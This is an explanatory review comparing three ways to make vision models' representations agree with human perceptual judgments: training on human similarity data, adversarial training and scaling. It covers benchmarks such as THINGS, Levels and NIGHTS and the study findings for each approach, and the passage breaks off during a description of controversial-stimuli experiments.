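# Training vision models on human perceptual judgments, compared with adversarial training and scaling

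## What does it mean for a vision model to agree with people, and how is it measured?

A computer vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and produces an output such as a category label. Engineers have long judged these models by their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, on which the best models now match or outperform people. But accuracy does not show how a model organises images. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that a standard ImageNet classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Most people would rather group a lizard with dogs and fish because they are all animals, even though they look quite different.

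Agreement of this kind is called representational alignment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which two or more information-processing systems agree in their internal representations, and treats measuring it and increasing it as separate aims. Developers might increase alignment between vision models and people in three ways. They can scale up, using larger models and more training data. They can use adversarial training, in which the training images carry small alterations chosen to raise the model's error as much as possible. Or they can train on data about how people judge or look at images, which is direct alignment. Comparing these methods requires a measure of agreement, and researchers use several that capture different things.

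### Representations and the distance between them

On the way from image to answer, a model computes a list of numbers, or vector. This vector is the image's representation. ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer (the dominant type of network in recent vision work), uses 768 numbers per image. The numbers act as coordinates, so each image becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space, and images whose vectors point in nearly the same direction are images that the model treats as alike. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity:

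s(i, j) = (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors for the two images. Cosine similarity is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some studies leave out the division and use the plain dot product, which gives longer vectors more weight. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* and found that cosine similarity nearly always matched human choices about as well as the dot product or better.

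A model acquires its representation mainly in pretraining, a long first phase on a large dataset. In this phase it may learn to predict category labels, to match photographs with their captions, or to recognise two altered views of one photograph as the same. Fine-tuning is a shorter second phase that continues the training on other data and changes some or all of the model's internal weights. A linear probe leaves the model frozen and trains only a simple classifier on top of its representations. If the probe does well, the representations already contained the information in a form that is easy to read out. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) fitted such a classifier to six frozen models to obtain comparable ImageNet accuracies. Muttenthaler and colleagues use the term "linear probing" differently in their 2022 study, where it means fitting a linear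 transformation to human similarity choices, without category labels.

### The odd-one-out task

People find it hard to score the similarity of image pairs consistently, so *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) recommends relative comparisons. In one such comparison, the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. The third image provides context for judging the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and a glass of milk may go together when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

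A model can do the same task without extra training. Suppose the images show a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and the model's similarity scores are 0.9 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra. The cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the human choice.

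For training, researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a, b) = exp(s(a, b)/τ) / [exp(s(i, j)/τ) + exp(s(i, k)/τ) + exp(s(j, k)/τ)]

where i, j and k are the three images, a and b are any two of them, and τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ = 1 the exponentials in the example are 2.46, 1.35 and 1.22, which sum to 5.03, and the probabilities come to about 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24. The model thus gives the candelabra a 49% chance of being the odd one out. A slight change to the model's weights usually leaves the top pair where it was, so raw accuracy offers training nothing to follow, whereas the probabilities move smoothly and training can push up the one that belongs to the human choice. They also express how close the call was, though only relative to the temperature. At τ = 0.1 the same similarities yield a probability of 99.7% for the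 candelabra. The answer stays the same and so does the accuracy.

### THINGS and the noise ceiling

The main source of odd-one-out choices is THINGS, a set of 1,854 images, each showing a different nameable object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, collected choices from workers recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The instructions told workers to focus on the object but gave no rule for choosing the odd one out, and the median choice took 2.8 seconds. The team dropped about 15% of the choices because the workers who made them had answered too fast, too repetitively or with inconsistent personal details. This left 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. They cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but each pair of images appears about eight times on average. *Characterizing universal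 object representations across vision models* (2026) still uses the public split of these data, with about 4.12 million triplets for training and 457,000 for validation.

A model that guesses at random scores 33.3%. No model can score 100%, because people disagree. For example, the triplet of knife, table and candelabra has no obvious answer. To estimate the best attainable score, or noise ceiling, Hebart and colleagues showed sets of 1,000 triplets to many different people and averaged the share who gave the most common answer to each triplet. Three such sets gave 67.7%, 68.7% and 68.9%. Vision papers tend to quote slightly lower figures from the same project, 67.2% in the 2022 study and 66.7% in the 2024 one, but the differences are too small to matter. If the ceiling is 66.7%, a model that scores 50% is halfway between chance and the ceiling.

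The ceiling measures agreement across a crowd, so it reveals little about how consistent each person is. When the same workers saw the same triplet again a little later, they repeated their choice 86% of the time. Memory of the first answer may have inflated that number, but much of the disagreement probably comes from stable differences between people, which a single model of "the human" cannot reproduce. It is still possible to come close to the ceiling. Hebart and colleagues fitted 66 numbers per object directly to the choices and predicted held-out choices with 64.1% accuracy. These numbers exist only for the 1,854 images in the set, whereas a vision model can be run on any image.

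### Levels

Triplets drawn at random from THINGS mostly mix unrelated objects, so they reveal little about finer distinctions, such as which of three dogs looks least like the others. The authors of the 2024 study therefore collected a second odd-one-out dataset, Levels, from ImageNet photographs. It has three types of triplet:

- coarse-grained, with images from three different categories
- fine-grained, with three images from one category
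- class-boundary, with two images from one category and one from another

ImageNet has many dog breeds and bird species, so Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped its classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those to keep these animals from dominating. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473 after excluding those who failed too many easy check trials, ran out of time too often or did not finish. Each participant judged 330 triplets, and five people saw each triplet. They also recorded response times as a rough sign of how unsure people were.

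Levels has a separate human ceiling for each type of triplet. The researchers compared each of the five people's answers with the majority answer of the other four. Agreement averaged 61.9% for coarse-grained triplets, 65.9% for fine-grained ones and 89.2% for those at class boundaries, where the task is close to plain category recognition. A model is scored on how often it matches the majority answer, which is steadier than any individual's, so it can exceed these ceilings without being more humanlike than a person. A single average over the three types would hide differences between them, since a model can do well at class boundaries from its ImageNet training alone.

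### Two-alternative choices and NIGHTS

In a second kind of comparison, a person or model chooses which of two images is more similar to a reference image, so chance is 50%. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), the two images were distorted copies of a small reference patch, so the choices concern blur, noise and similar low-level damage. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted judgments about differences in pose, layout, viewpoint, shape and colour between pictures of the same kind of thing, which fall between low-level damage and the broad categories of THINGS.

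Their dataset, NIGHTS, consists of synthetic images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The team prompted it with "An image of a" and a category name, and formed 100,000 triplets, each made up of three images from the same prompt. Workers judged the triplets in ten rounds. Only triplets with unanimous votes advanced after each round, and the final set kept those with at least six votes. This left 20,019 triplets, with seven votes each on average. To check quality, the team included an exact copy of the reference as one of the options in some trials. They discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who got at least one of these trials wrong.

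The filter helps NIGHTS capture judgments that are quick, automatic and common to all viewers. It also removes four out of five triplets, the ones on which people differ. A high score on NIGHTS therefore shows that a model agrees with people on triplets where people agree with one another, and the ceiling is close to 100% by construction. Percentages on NIGHTS and THINGS are not comparable, even after adjusting for their different chance levels.

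### Comparing whole sets of similarities

Older psychological datasets often contain a similarity value for every pair in a small set of images. Participants may rate pairs on a scale from 0 to 10, or drag pictures around a screen so that similar ones lie close together. Representational similarity analysis compares such data with a model. The researcher builds one table of pairwise similarities from the human data and another from the model's representations, then computes the Spearman correlation between them, counting each pair once. This correlation measures only how similarly the two tables rank the pairs. It is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The 2022 study used this method on two image sets from arrangement tasks, one with 118 images and one with 144, each with 20 participants.

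In the cat, dog and candelabra example, suppose people rate the similarity of cat and dog at 8, cat and candelabra at 1, and dog and candelabra at 2. A model that reverses the order of the last two pairs still agrees that the candelabra is the odd one out, but its rank correlation with the human ratings is only 0.5. Rank correlation therefore reflects the order of dissimilar pairs, which the odd-one-out task ignores. It does not reflect how far apart the ratings are, and because the human ratings are usually averaged over participants, it hides disagreement between them. In a varied set, most pairs also combine items from different categories, so the result depends heavily on broad distinctions.

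### Importance maps and category labels

Besides judging similarity alike, a model and a person can agree on which parts of an image matter for recognising the object. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) measures this second kind of agreement. Its human data come mostly from ClickMe, a game in which a player uncovers parts of a photograph until a partner, in this case a neural network, can name what it shows. The game covers about 196,000 ImageNet images, and a map for each image gives the probability that players clicked each pixel. Clicktionary, a smaller set of 200 images, used human partners and is more reliable.

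The corresponding map for the model shows how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two maps, divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the human players. A raw correlation of 0.33 thus becomes 50%. Because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, a map that simply favors the center can score well. Fel and colleagues tested this by using the average ClickMe map for every image, and only 42 of their 84 networks scored higher. The score also measures only where the useful features are. Two observers may rely on the same patch and draw different conclusions from it, so the same team ran a separate experiment on how people use the features. In it, 199 participants saw images with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether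 each showed an animal.

Most comparisons between networks and people have used category labels, and in particular mistakes. Two observers who are each right on 90% of images will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Error consistency measures agreement beyond that baseline. If the observers are both right or both wrong on 91% of images, the score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The score shows whether a model mislabels the same images as people do. Images that both observers label correctly give no information about how either one relates one category to another, and the usual form of the measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different.

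### Two kinds of robustness

Claims that human-like models are more "robust" can refer to two different properties. Attack robustness is accuracy on images that someone has altered to make the model fail, within a stated limit, such as changing no pixel by more than a few brightness steps out of 255. The attacker usually computes the alteration for one particular model, and it can be invisible to a person. Shift robustness is accuracy on images that differ in kind from the training images but that nobody has tuned against the model, such as photos taken in fog when the training photos were clear.

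Several variants of the ImageNet test set measure shift robustness. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes collecting new photographs for it by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell significantly, but the ranking of models hardly changed. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes two other variants. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of familiar objects, and ImageNet-C applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to the original test images. The changes in ImageNet-C are artificial but do not depend on the model, so they count as a shift rather than an attack. ImageNet-ReaL gives a better estimate of clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, rather than testing shifts or attacks. It keeps the original test photographs but replaces their labels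 with more careful ones, which allow several correct answers.

ImageNet-A causes the most confusion because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, called its images adversarial examples even though they selected the photographs for difficulty and didn't alter any pixels. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet categories, discarded every one that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly or almost correctly, and then chose clear, single-subject images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 entered the final set of 7,500 images. The researchers estimate that people still label about 90% of the images correctly. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% correctly.

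ImageNet-A tests shift robustness because its images are natural, fixed in advance and the same for every model. A higher score is not evidence that a model resists attacks, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks, lowered accuracy on these images. Scores also depend on how the images were chosen. ResNet-50 got every image wrong, so a model can score higher simply by making different mistakes from ResNet-50. Comparisons are therefore cleanest between two versions of the same model, before and after a change in training.

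## How human-like do models become through ordinary training, and does scale help?

Most vision models are not trained on human similarity judgments, so any agreement they show with people is a by-product of their pretraining. In a 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured this agreement in nearly 80 pretrained models, from AlexNet, a small network from the early 2010s, to ViT-G, a giant vision transformer trained on about three billion images. They used cosine similarities to determine each model's odd one out in the THINGS triplets, without fitting anything to human data, and looked for the properties that predicted a model's score.

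### What predicted odd-one-out accuracy

ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with odd-one-out accuracy, which measures how often a model agrees with people about which of three images is the odd one out. AlexNet labels 56.5% of ImageNet test images correctly and agrees with people on 50.5% of triplets, while the much larger NASNet-L reaches 80.8% on ImageNet and only 51.7% on the triplets. To check whether the triplet format caused the weak correlation, the researchers built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small images whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. Each triplet had two images from one group and one from another. Accuracy at picking the image from the other group had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, so the format does not explain the weak correlation with human choices.

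Published models differ in many ways at once, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared sets of models that differed in only one factor. Architecture and size had little effect on odd-one-out accuracy. Going from a 50-layer to a 101-layer ResNet with the same training raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.9% to 78.6% but left odd-one-out accuracy at about 51%.

The training objective mattered much more. One ResNet-50 was trained with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others. Another was trained with a cosine softmax, which compares vectors only by direction. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost identical, at 77.6% and 77.9%, but their choices matched people's on 45.8% and 52.8% of triplets, respectively. Self-supervised models, which learn without labels, varied too. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which are trained to give similar representations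 to two views of one photograph and dissimilar representations to different photographs, scored 47.3% and 47.9%. Barlow Twins and SwAV, whose objectives do not contrast examples in this way, scored about 42% despite higher ImageNet accuracy.

Training data mattered as well. A ViT-B trained on standard ImageNet scored 38.3%, while one trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many photographs and far more categories, scored 44.6%. ViT-G reached 53.9%, but it combines more data with a bigger network, so it is impossible to tell from its score alone how much each contributed.

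The benefit of image and text data is harder to see. CLIP learns to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions, yet its largest transformer version scored 46.7%, below AlexNet. Among the image-text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower. The researchers then froze each model, fitted a linear transformation of its representations to human choices, and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. With this transformation, the image-text models reached about 60% to 61%, against 56.7% for the cosine-softmax ResNet-50, one of the best ImageNet models. Diverse data had evidently put more of the information people use into the representations, but the raw distances between them did not weight it as people do.

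More data of the same kind brought little further gain. Models trained on image-text datasets of 400 million to 6.6 billion images all scored between roughly 60% and 61.5%, as did ViT-G. The study concluded that more data was unlikely to close the gap to the 67% noise ceiling, though this extrapolates from about a dozen models. The gap that can be closed in practice may also be smaller, because even representations fitted directly to the human choices reach only about 64%.

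### Why better classifiers do not become steadily more human-like

A classifier is trained to separate its categories. Once it can tell lizards from ferns and from fish, the labels give it no reason to place lizards closer to fish than to ferns. The 2024 Levels results fit this explanation. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested three sizes of vision transformer trained on ImageNet, several models trained in other ways, and two of Google's Gemini models, which take both images and text as input.

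| Model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ImageNet labels | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B, ImageNet without labels | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, larger image set without labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, images and text | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
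| SigLIP So400m, images and text | 50.2% | 57.3% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked in words | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked in words | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

ViT-L, the largest of the three ImageNet classifiers, had the best class-boundary score of any model in the table and the worst scores on the other two types of triplet. Its coarse-grained accuracy was barely above chance. Training on class labels had taught it to tell the classes apart but little about how categories relate to one another.

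Size does not always have this effect. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, comes in two sizes trained on images and text from the same source, and the larger model did better on all three types of triplet. But its rank correlations with two older sets of human similarity data were lower than the smaller model's (0.23 versus 0.28, and 0.27 versus 0.33), so even within this pair the effect of size depends on the measure.

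Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other on coarse-grained triplets, and slightly more at class boundaries. Its scores are only loosely comparable with those in the other rows, because the researchers showed Gemini three images in sequence and asked in words which was least similar to the others, whereas they computed the other models' answers from distances between representations. Gemini could therefore draw on what it had learned from text, so a good answer does not show that its image representations are organised like people's. Even so, the much smaller DINOv1, trained only on ImageNet photographs, did better on fine-grained triplets. These scores are for 2025 models, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemini.

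*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* breaks the similarity structure of 162 models into separate dimensions and counts how often each one recurs across models. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgments better. Model size did not explain which dimensions became widely shared, and neither did performance, architecture, objective or training data.

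### Mistakes, texture and shape

Scale looked more promising in older research that compared the errors of models and people. According to the 2022 study's review of this work, networks trained on ImageNet made errors very different from people's, but Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on larger datasets made somewhat more human-like errors.

The same research group had earlier tested whether networks rely on shape or texture, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of such images that an observer classifies by shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts human shape bias at about 96%. Standard ImageNet networks rely much more on texture, though training on larger datasets reduces that reliance.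 In 2023 a Google team reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters had come closer to human shape bias than earlier models.

Later findings make shape bias a less convincing sign of human-like vision. It measures a preference for shape over texture, so a model can favour shape without representing it well. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite Wolff and colleagues (2026), who partly reproduced the human-like shape bias of image-generating models by filtering fine detail out of an ordinary classifier's input. They also cite a 2024 analysis in which latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, matched human odd-one-out choices no better than standard ImageNet classifiers did. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that the choice between shape and texture is artificial, and that a robust system would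 combine local texture with the overall arrangement of parts.

Harder tests of shape still show a large gap between people and models, which very large datasets appear to narrow. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognised objects from 12 everyday categories in pictures that included highly fragmented black-and-white versions. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people did well even when little of the outline remained, while most networks were barely above chance. Only networks trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance. People also recognised objects more easily when the fragments followed the direction of the outline. Networks with this bias did better on the task, and the bias grew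 with the size of the training set.

Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, describes a test of global shape that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published in *iScience*. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner detail but destroyed the overall outline. None of more than 200 networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. Larger networks may still have come closer to people than smaller ones, as they did on fragmented outlines.

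In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias is built into purely feed-forward convolutional networks because they build their representations from small neighbouring patches, and that only new architectures will remove it. On odd-one-out choices, at least, a convolutional architecture has not been an obstacle. After the linear transformation, CLIP's convolutional versions scored 59.9% to 61.1% and its transformers 60.5% to 60.7%.

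### Larger models agree less about image distortions

For low-level damage such as blur and noise, scale seems to reduce agreement with human judgments. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) used TID2013, a dataset that pairs 25 original images with 3,000 distorted versions (24 types of distortion at five strengths) and includes human ratings of how strong each change looks. For each pair, they measured the distance between a vision transformer's representations of the two images, then computed the rank correlation between these distances and the ratings. The models came from a public collection that systematically varies size, data and training settings.

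Larger models agreed less with people regardless of the dataset. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made almost no difference when the total number of images shown stayed the same. Showing each image more often lowered agreement, most of all in the largest models. Stronger regularization and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping or colour changes) also lowered agreement.

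A likely reason is that classification rewards a model for ignoring such changes. A slightly blurred dog is still labeled a dog, and augmentation reinforces this by pairing altered images with unchanged labels. A person judging how different two pictures look, however, has to notice these changes. The information may still be present earlier in the network. According to the 2022 study's review, the middle layers of small networks best match human judgments of distortion, while final layers best match odd-one-out choices. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured only the encoder's output, so they may have missed information that large models represent in earlier layers and then discard.

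### Raising agreement without greater scale

If the objective matters more than size, changing the objective should raise agreement in a small model. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, changed the objective by replacing ImageNet's 1,000 labels with as few as two. They ran the photographs through a pretrained network and found the principal components of its representations, the directions along which the representations vary most. They then split the images at the median of the first component, again at the median of the second, and so on. Each image's label records whether it falls above or below each median, so n splits give 2ⁿ classes. Three splits give eight classes, and each label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits when there are 1,000 classes.

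When networks were trained from scratch on these labels, with as few as eight classes, their similarity structure matched human judgments on THINGS much better than that of a 1,000-class version trained on the same images with the same settings. They also matched those judgments better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a recent large self-supervised model.

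Scale entered indirectly, because some of the labels came from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. But Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with labels from AlexNet and with broad categories from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings. Their measure, rank correlation over all pairs of objects, also favours coarse training because it rewards the broad distinctions that networks learn from these labels. The result is weaker evidence about whether such a network would judge the similarities among three dogs as people do.

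It also casts doubt on an explanation that Muttenthaler and colleagues gave in 2024. They found weaker agreement for networks trained on Ecoset, a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but designed to resemble human visual experience, than for networks trained on ImageNet. They attributed the difference mainly to Ecoset having 565 categories instead of 1,000. Yet Ecoset networks did better in six of the twelve comparisons on Levels, and the coarse labels raised agreement with far fewer categories. The choice of categories may matter more than their number. When Mehta and Bonner derived labels from raw pixels instead, the networks matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain worse than an untrained network did.

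Chang Ortega and colleagues varied a different part of the objective. A discriminative model learns which category an image belongs to, p(y|x), and a generative model learns how probable the image itself is, p(x). Their networks did both with one set of category scores f(x)[y]:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′])  and  p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y′]) / Z

The sums run over all categories y′, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every score for an image leaves p(y|x) unchanged and raises p(x). The differences between the scores can therefore identify the category, while their overall level indicates how realistic the image is. The team trained networks with the same architecture and data at eleven values of α, which sets the balance between the two kinds of training, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative).

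The best value was between the two extremes on all six human benchmarks. It was about 0.3 for matching ClickMe importance maps, 0.8 for reproducing how people's labels spread over ambiguous images, and around 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four, which covered distortions, gloss, errors on altered images, and shape versus texture. Six intermediate results are weak evidence on their own, because nine of the eleven settings are intermediate and picking the best at random would produce this outcome about 30% of the time. The clustering around the middle is stronger evidence. The best hybrids reached a shape bias of nearly 0.7, well below that of people, and their errors were less human-like than those of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which had much more data and also learned from text. None of the six benchmarks tested odd-one-out choices.

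### Which human measures improve with scale

Scale helps most when human-likeness is measured on tasks with a right answer, such as recognising a banana from a broken outline. A model that recognises more objects under more conditions will agree with people more often and make fewer mistakes that people would not make. The evidence suggests that the amount and variety of data matter more than the number of parameters, but few comparisons isolate either factor, because the models trained on the most data also tend to be large and to have different objectives.

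Similarity judgments have no right answer of this kind. Varied data makes the relevant information available, but training a larger classifier doesn't teach it to weight that information as people do, and the gains level off. On distortions, the classification objective conflicts with the human judgment, and larger models do worse. Agreement between models and people on which parts of an image matter has also fallen as ImageNet accuracy has risen. Training on human judgments can therefore still improve on what scale achieves, though it tends to add less to models that are already strong.

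## How human-like do models become through adversarial training?

Adversarial training uses the same photographs and labels as ordinary classifier training, but alters each photograph, within a small limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible. Engineers developed it to defend models against attacks. Human judgment affects the training only through the limit, which engineers set low enough that people would still name the same object. Even so, the resulting models resemble people in several ways that ordinary classifiers do not.

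### The objective and the attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an image and y is its correct label. The loss L increases as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over training images. S is the set of alterations δ that the limit allows. The inner maximum is the attack, which keeps the weights fixed and searches for the allowed alteration that produces the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on images altered this way.

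A common limit for ImageNet models is 4/255. Each pixel in a digital image has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 4. These changes are tiny, but the attacker can make them to all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image at once. Other studies instead limit the total size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ2 norm), with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Some pixels can then change a lot if others change little.

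Nobody can check every allowed alteration, so developers search for a bad one with projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L))

The search starts from a random point within the limit. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each colour value would increase the loss, and each value moves a step of size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. With a limit of 4 and a step of 2, a red value of 100 might start at 101, move to 103, then to 105, and drop back to 104. After a few rounds, the model trains on the altered image with the original label. Each round needs its own pass through the network, so training with three rounds takes roughly four times as much computation.

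The search could miss alterations much more harmful than the one it finds. Mądry and colleagues tested this on small images by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several examples, and the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests, but does not guarantee, that one run finds an alteration about as harmful as any that a gradient-based attack would find.

### Why the features might become more human-like

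An ordinary classifier learns any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. Faint patterns are of little use in adversarial training, because the attack can erase or reverse them in every image. Features remain useful if they take a large change to remove, such as the outline of a dog. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that training a model to ignore changes that people ignore encourages it to use features that people use. This is not guaranteed, since a pattern can be too large for the attack to erase and still play no part in human vision.

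Engstrom and colleagues examined the models' features by altering one photograph to make its representation match that of a second, unrelated photograph. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the first photograph reached nearly the same representation as the second but still looked like itself. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it came to look like the second. The same happened with images from categories that the model had not seen in training. When the researchers kept the alteration small, the adversarially trained model's representation could not get close to the target.

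They also altered images to raise a single number in the representation. This produced recognisable features such as stripes or red limbs in the robust model, but mostly meaningless patterns in the ordinary one. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the image changes that alter the model's output fastest are ones people can recognise. The study's evidence is mainly example images, without measurements from human observers.

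Robust models also resemble people in how they represent video. Earlier research found that human vision "straightens" natural video, meaning that its representation changes direction less from frame to frame than the raw pixels do. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measured the angle between successive changes in a model's representation. Every adversarially trained classifier had smaller angles than its ordinary counterpart, and most had smaller angles than the pixels. Models built to withstand noise and blur did not show this effect, so it seems to be specific to robustness against attacks. The effect was also absent in models that outline objects or predict the next frame, for which a straight path is less useful.

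### Small changes that alter what people see

If robust models respond to the same features as people, an attack on such a model should also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with photographs from nine animal categories. They altered the photographs using ResNet-50 models and showed each altered image for 200 milliseconds to online participants, who picked one of the nine categories. The largest alterations had an ℓ2 norm of 30, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Random alterations of that size do not affect people's answers.

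After alterations of the same size computed from a robust model, about 90% of participants' answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and blending in part of a photograph of the target animal had almost none either. The robust model's alterations also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet, succeeding 55% of the time.

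The match was incomplete, since people needed an alteration about twice as large as a robust model did to be equally affected. Gaziv and colleagues made this comparison with a second model of the same type, trained from a different random start, because nobody can compute an attack for a human brain directly. Models trained with a limit of 3 produced more effective alterations than those trained with a limit of 1 or 10, so raising the limit in adversarial training did not always help.

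An attack looks for small changes that affect the model. A model can also make the opposite error, barely responding to a large change that people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such changes by starting with random noise and adjusting it until one stage of a model responded almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph. The resulting image, called a model metamer, produces nearly the same responses as the photograph from that stage onward. If the model is insensitive only to differences that people also ignore, people should recognise the same object in both images.

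In two experiments with about 20 people each, participants sorted metamers from ten ordinary vision models into 16 categories. Their accuracy was close to chance for metamers from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Metamers from adversarially trained models were easier to recognise, but in every model tested, those from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural photographs. A model's robustness to attacks did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. One reason may be that adversarial training penalises a model for reacting to small changes but only indirectly discourages it from ignoring large ones.

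Other models also often failed to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of what each model ignores therefore seems peculiar to that model, rather than something the recognition task requires it to ignore.

### Where robust models and people draw category boundaries

Gaziv's results show that robust models and people respond to some of the same changes, but they don't show that both switch categories at the same point. Ordinary photographs are a poor test of this, because accurate models and people usually give the same answer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models confidently disagree. At least one of the models must then disagree with any given person.

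In an earlier experiment on small, simple images, Golan and colleagues (2020) found that people tended to side with a robust model against an ordinary one. When two robust models disagreed, however, the images were often unrecognisable, so human answers revealed little about where the category boundaries lay. Reznik and colleagues avoided this by creating their images with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of objects. An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's input to minimise

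−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f and g are the two classifiers, and A and B are different categories. The value is low only when f is confident that image x shows A and g is confident that it shows B. The search covered all six pairings of four robust ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) and eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship. It produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them by choosing between the two categories, which gave ten judgments per image.

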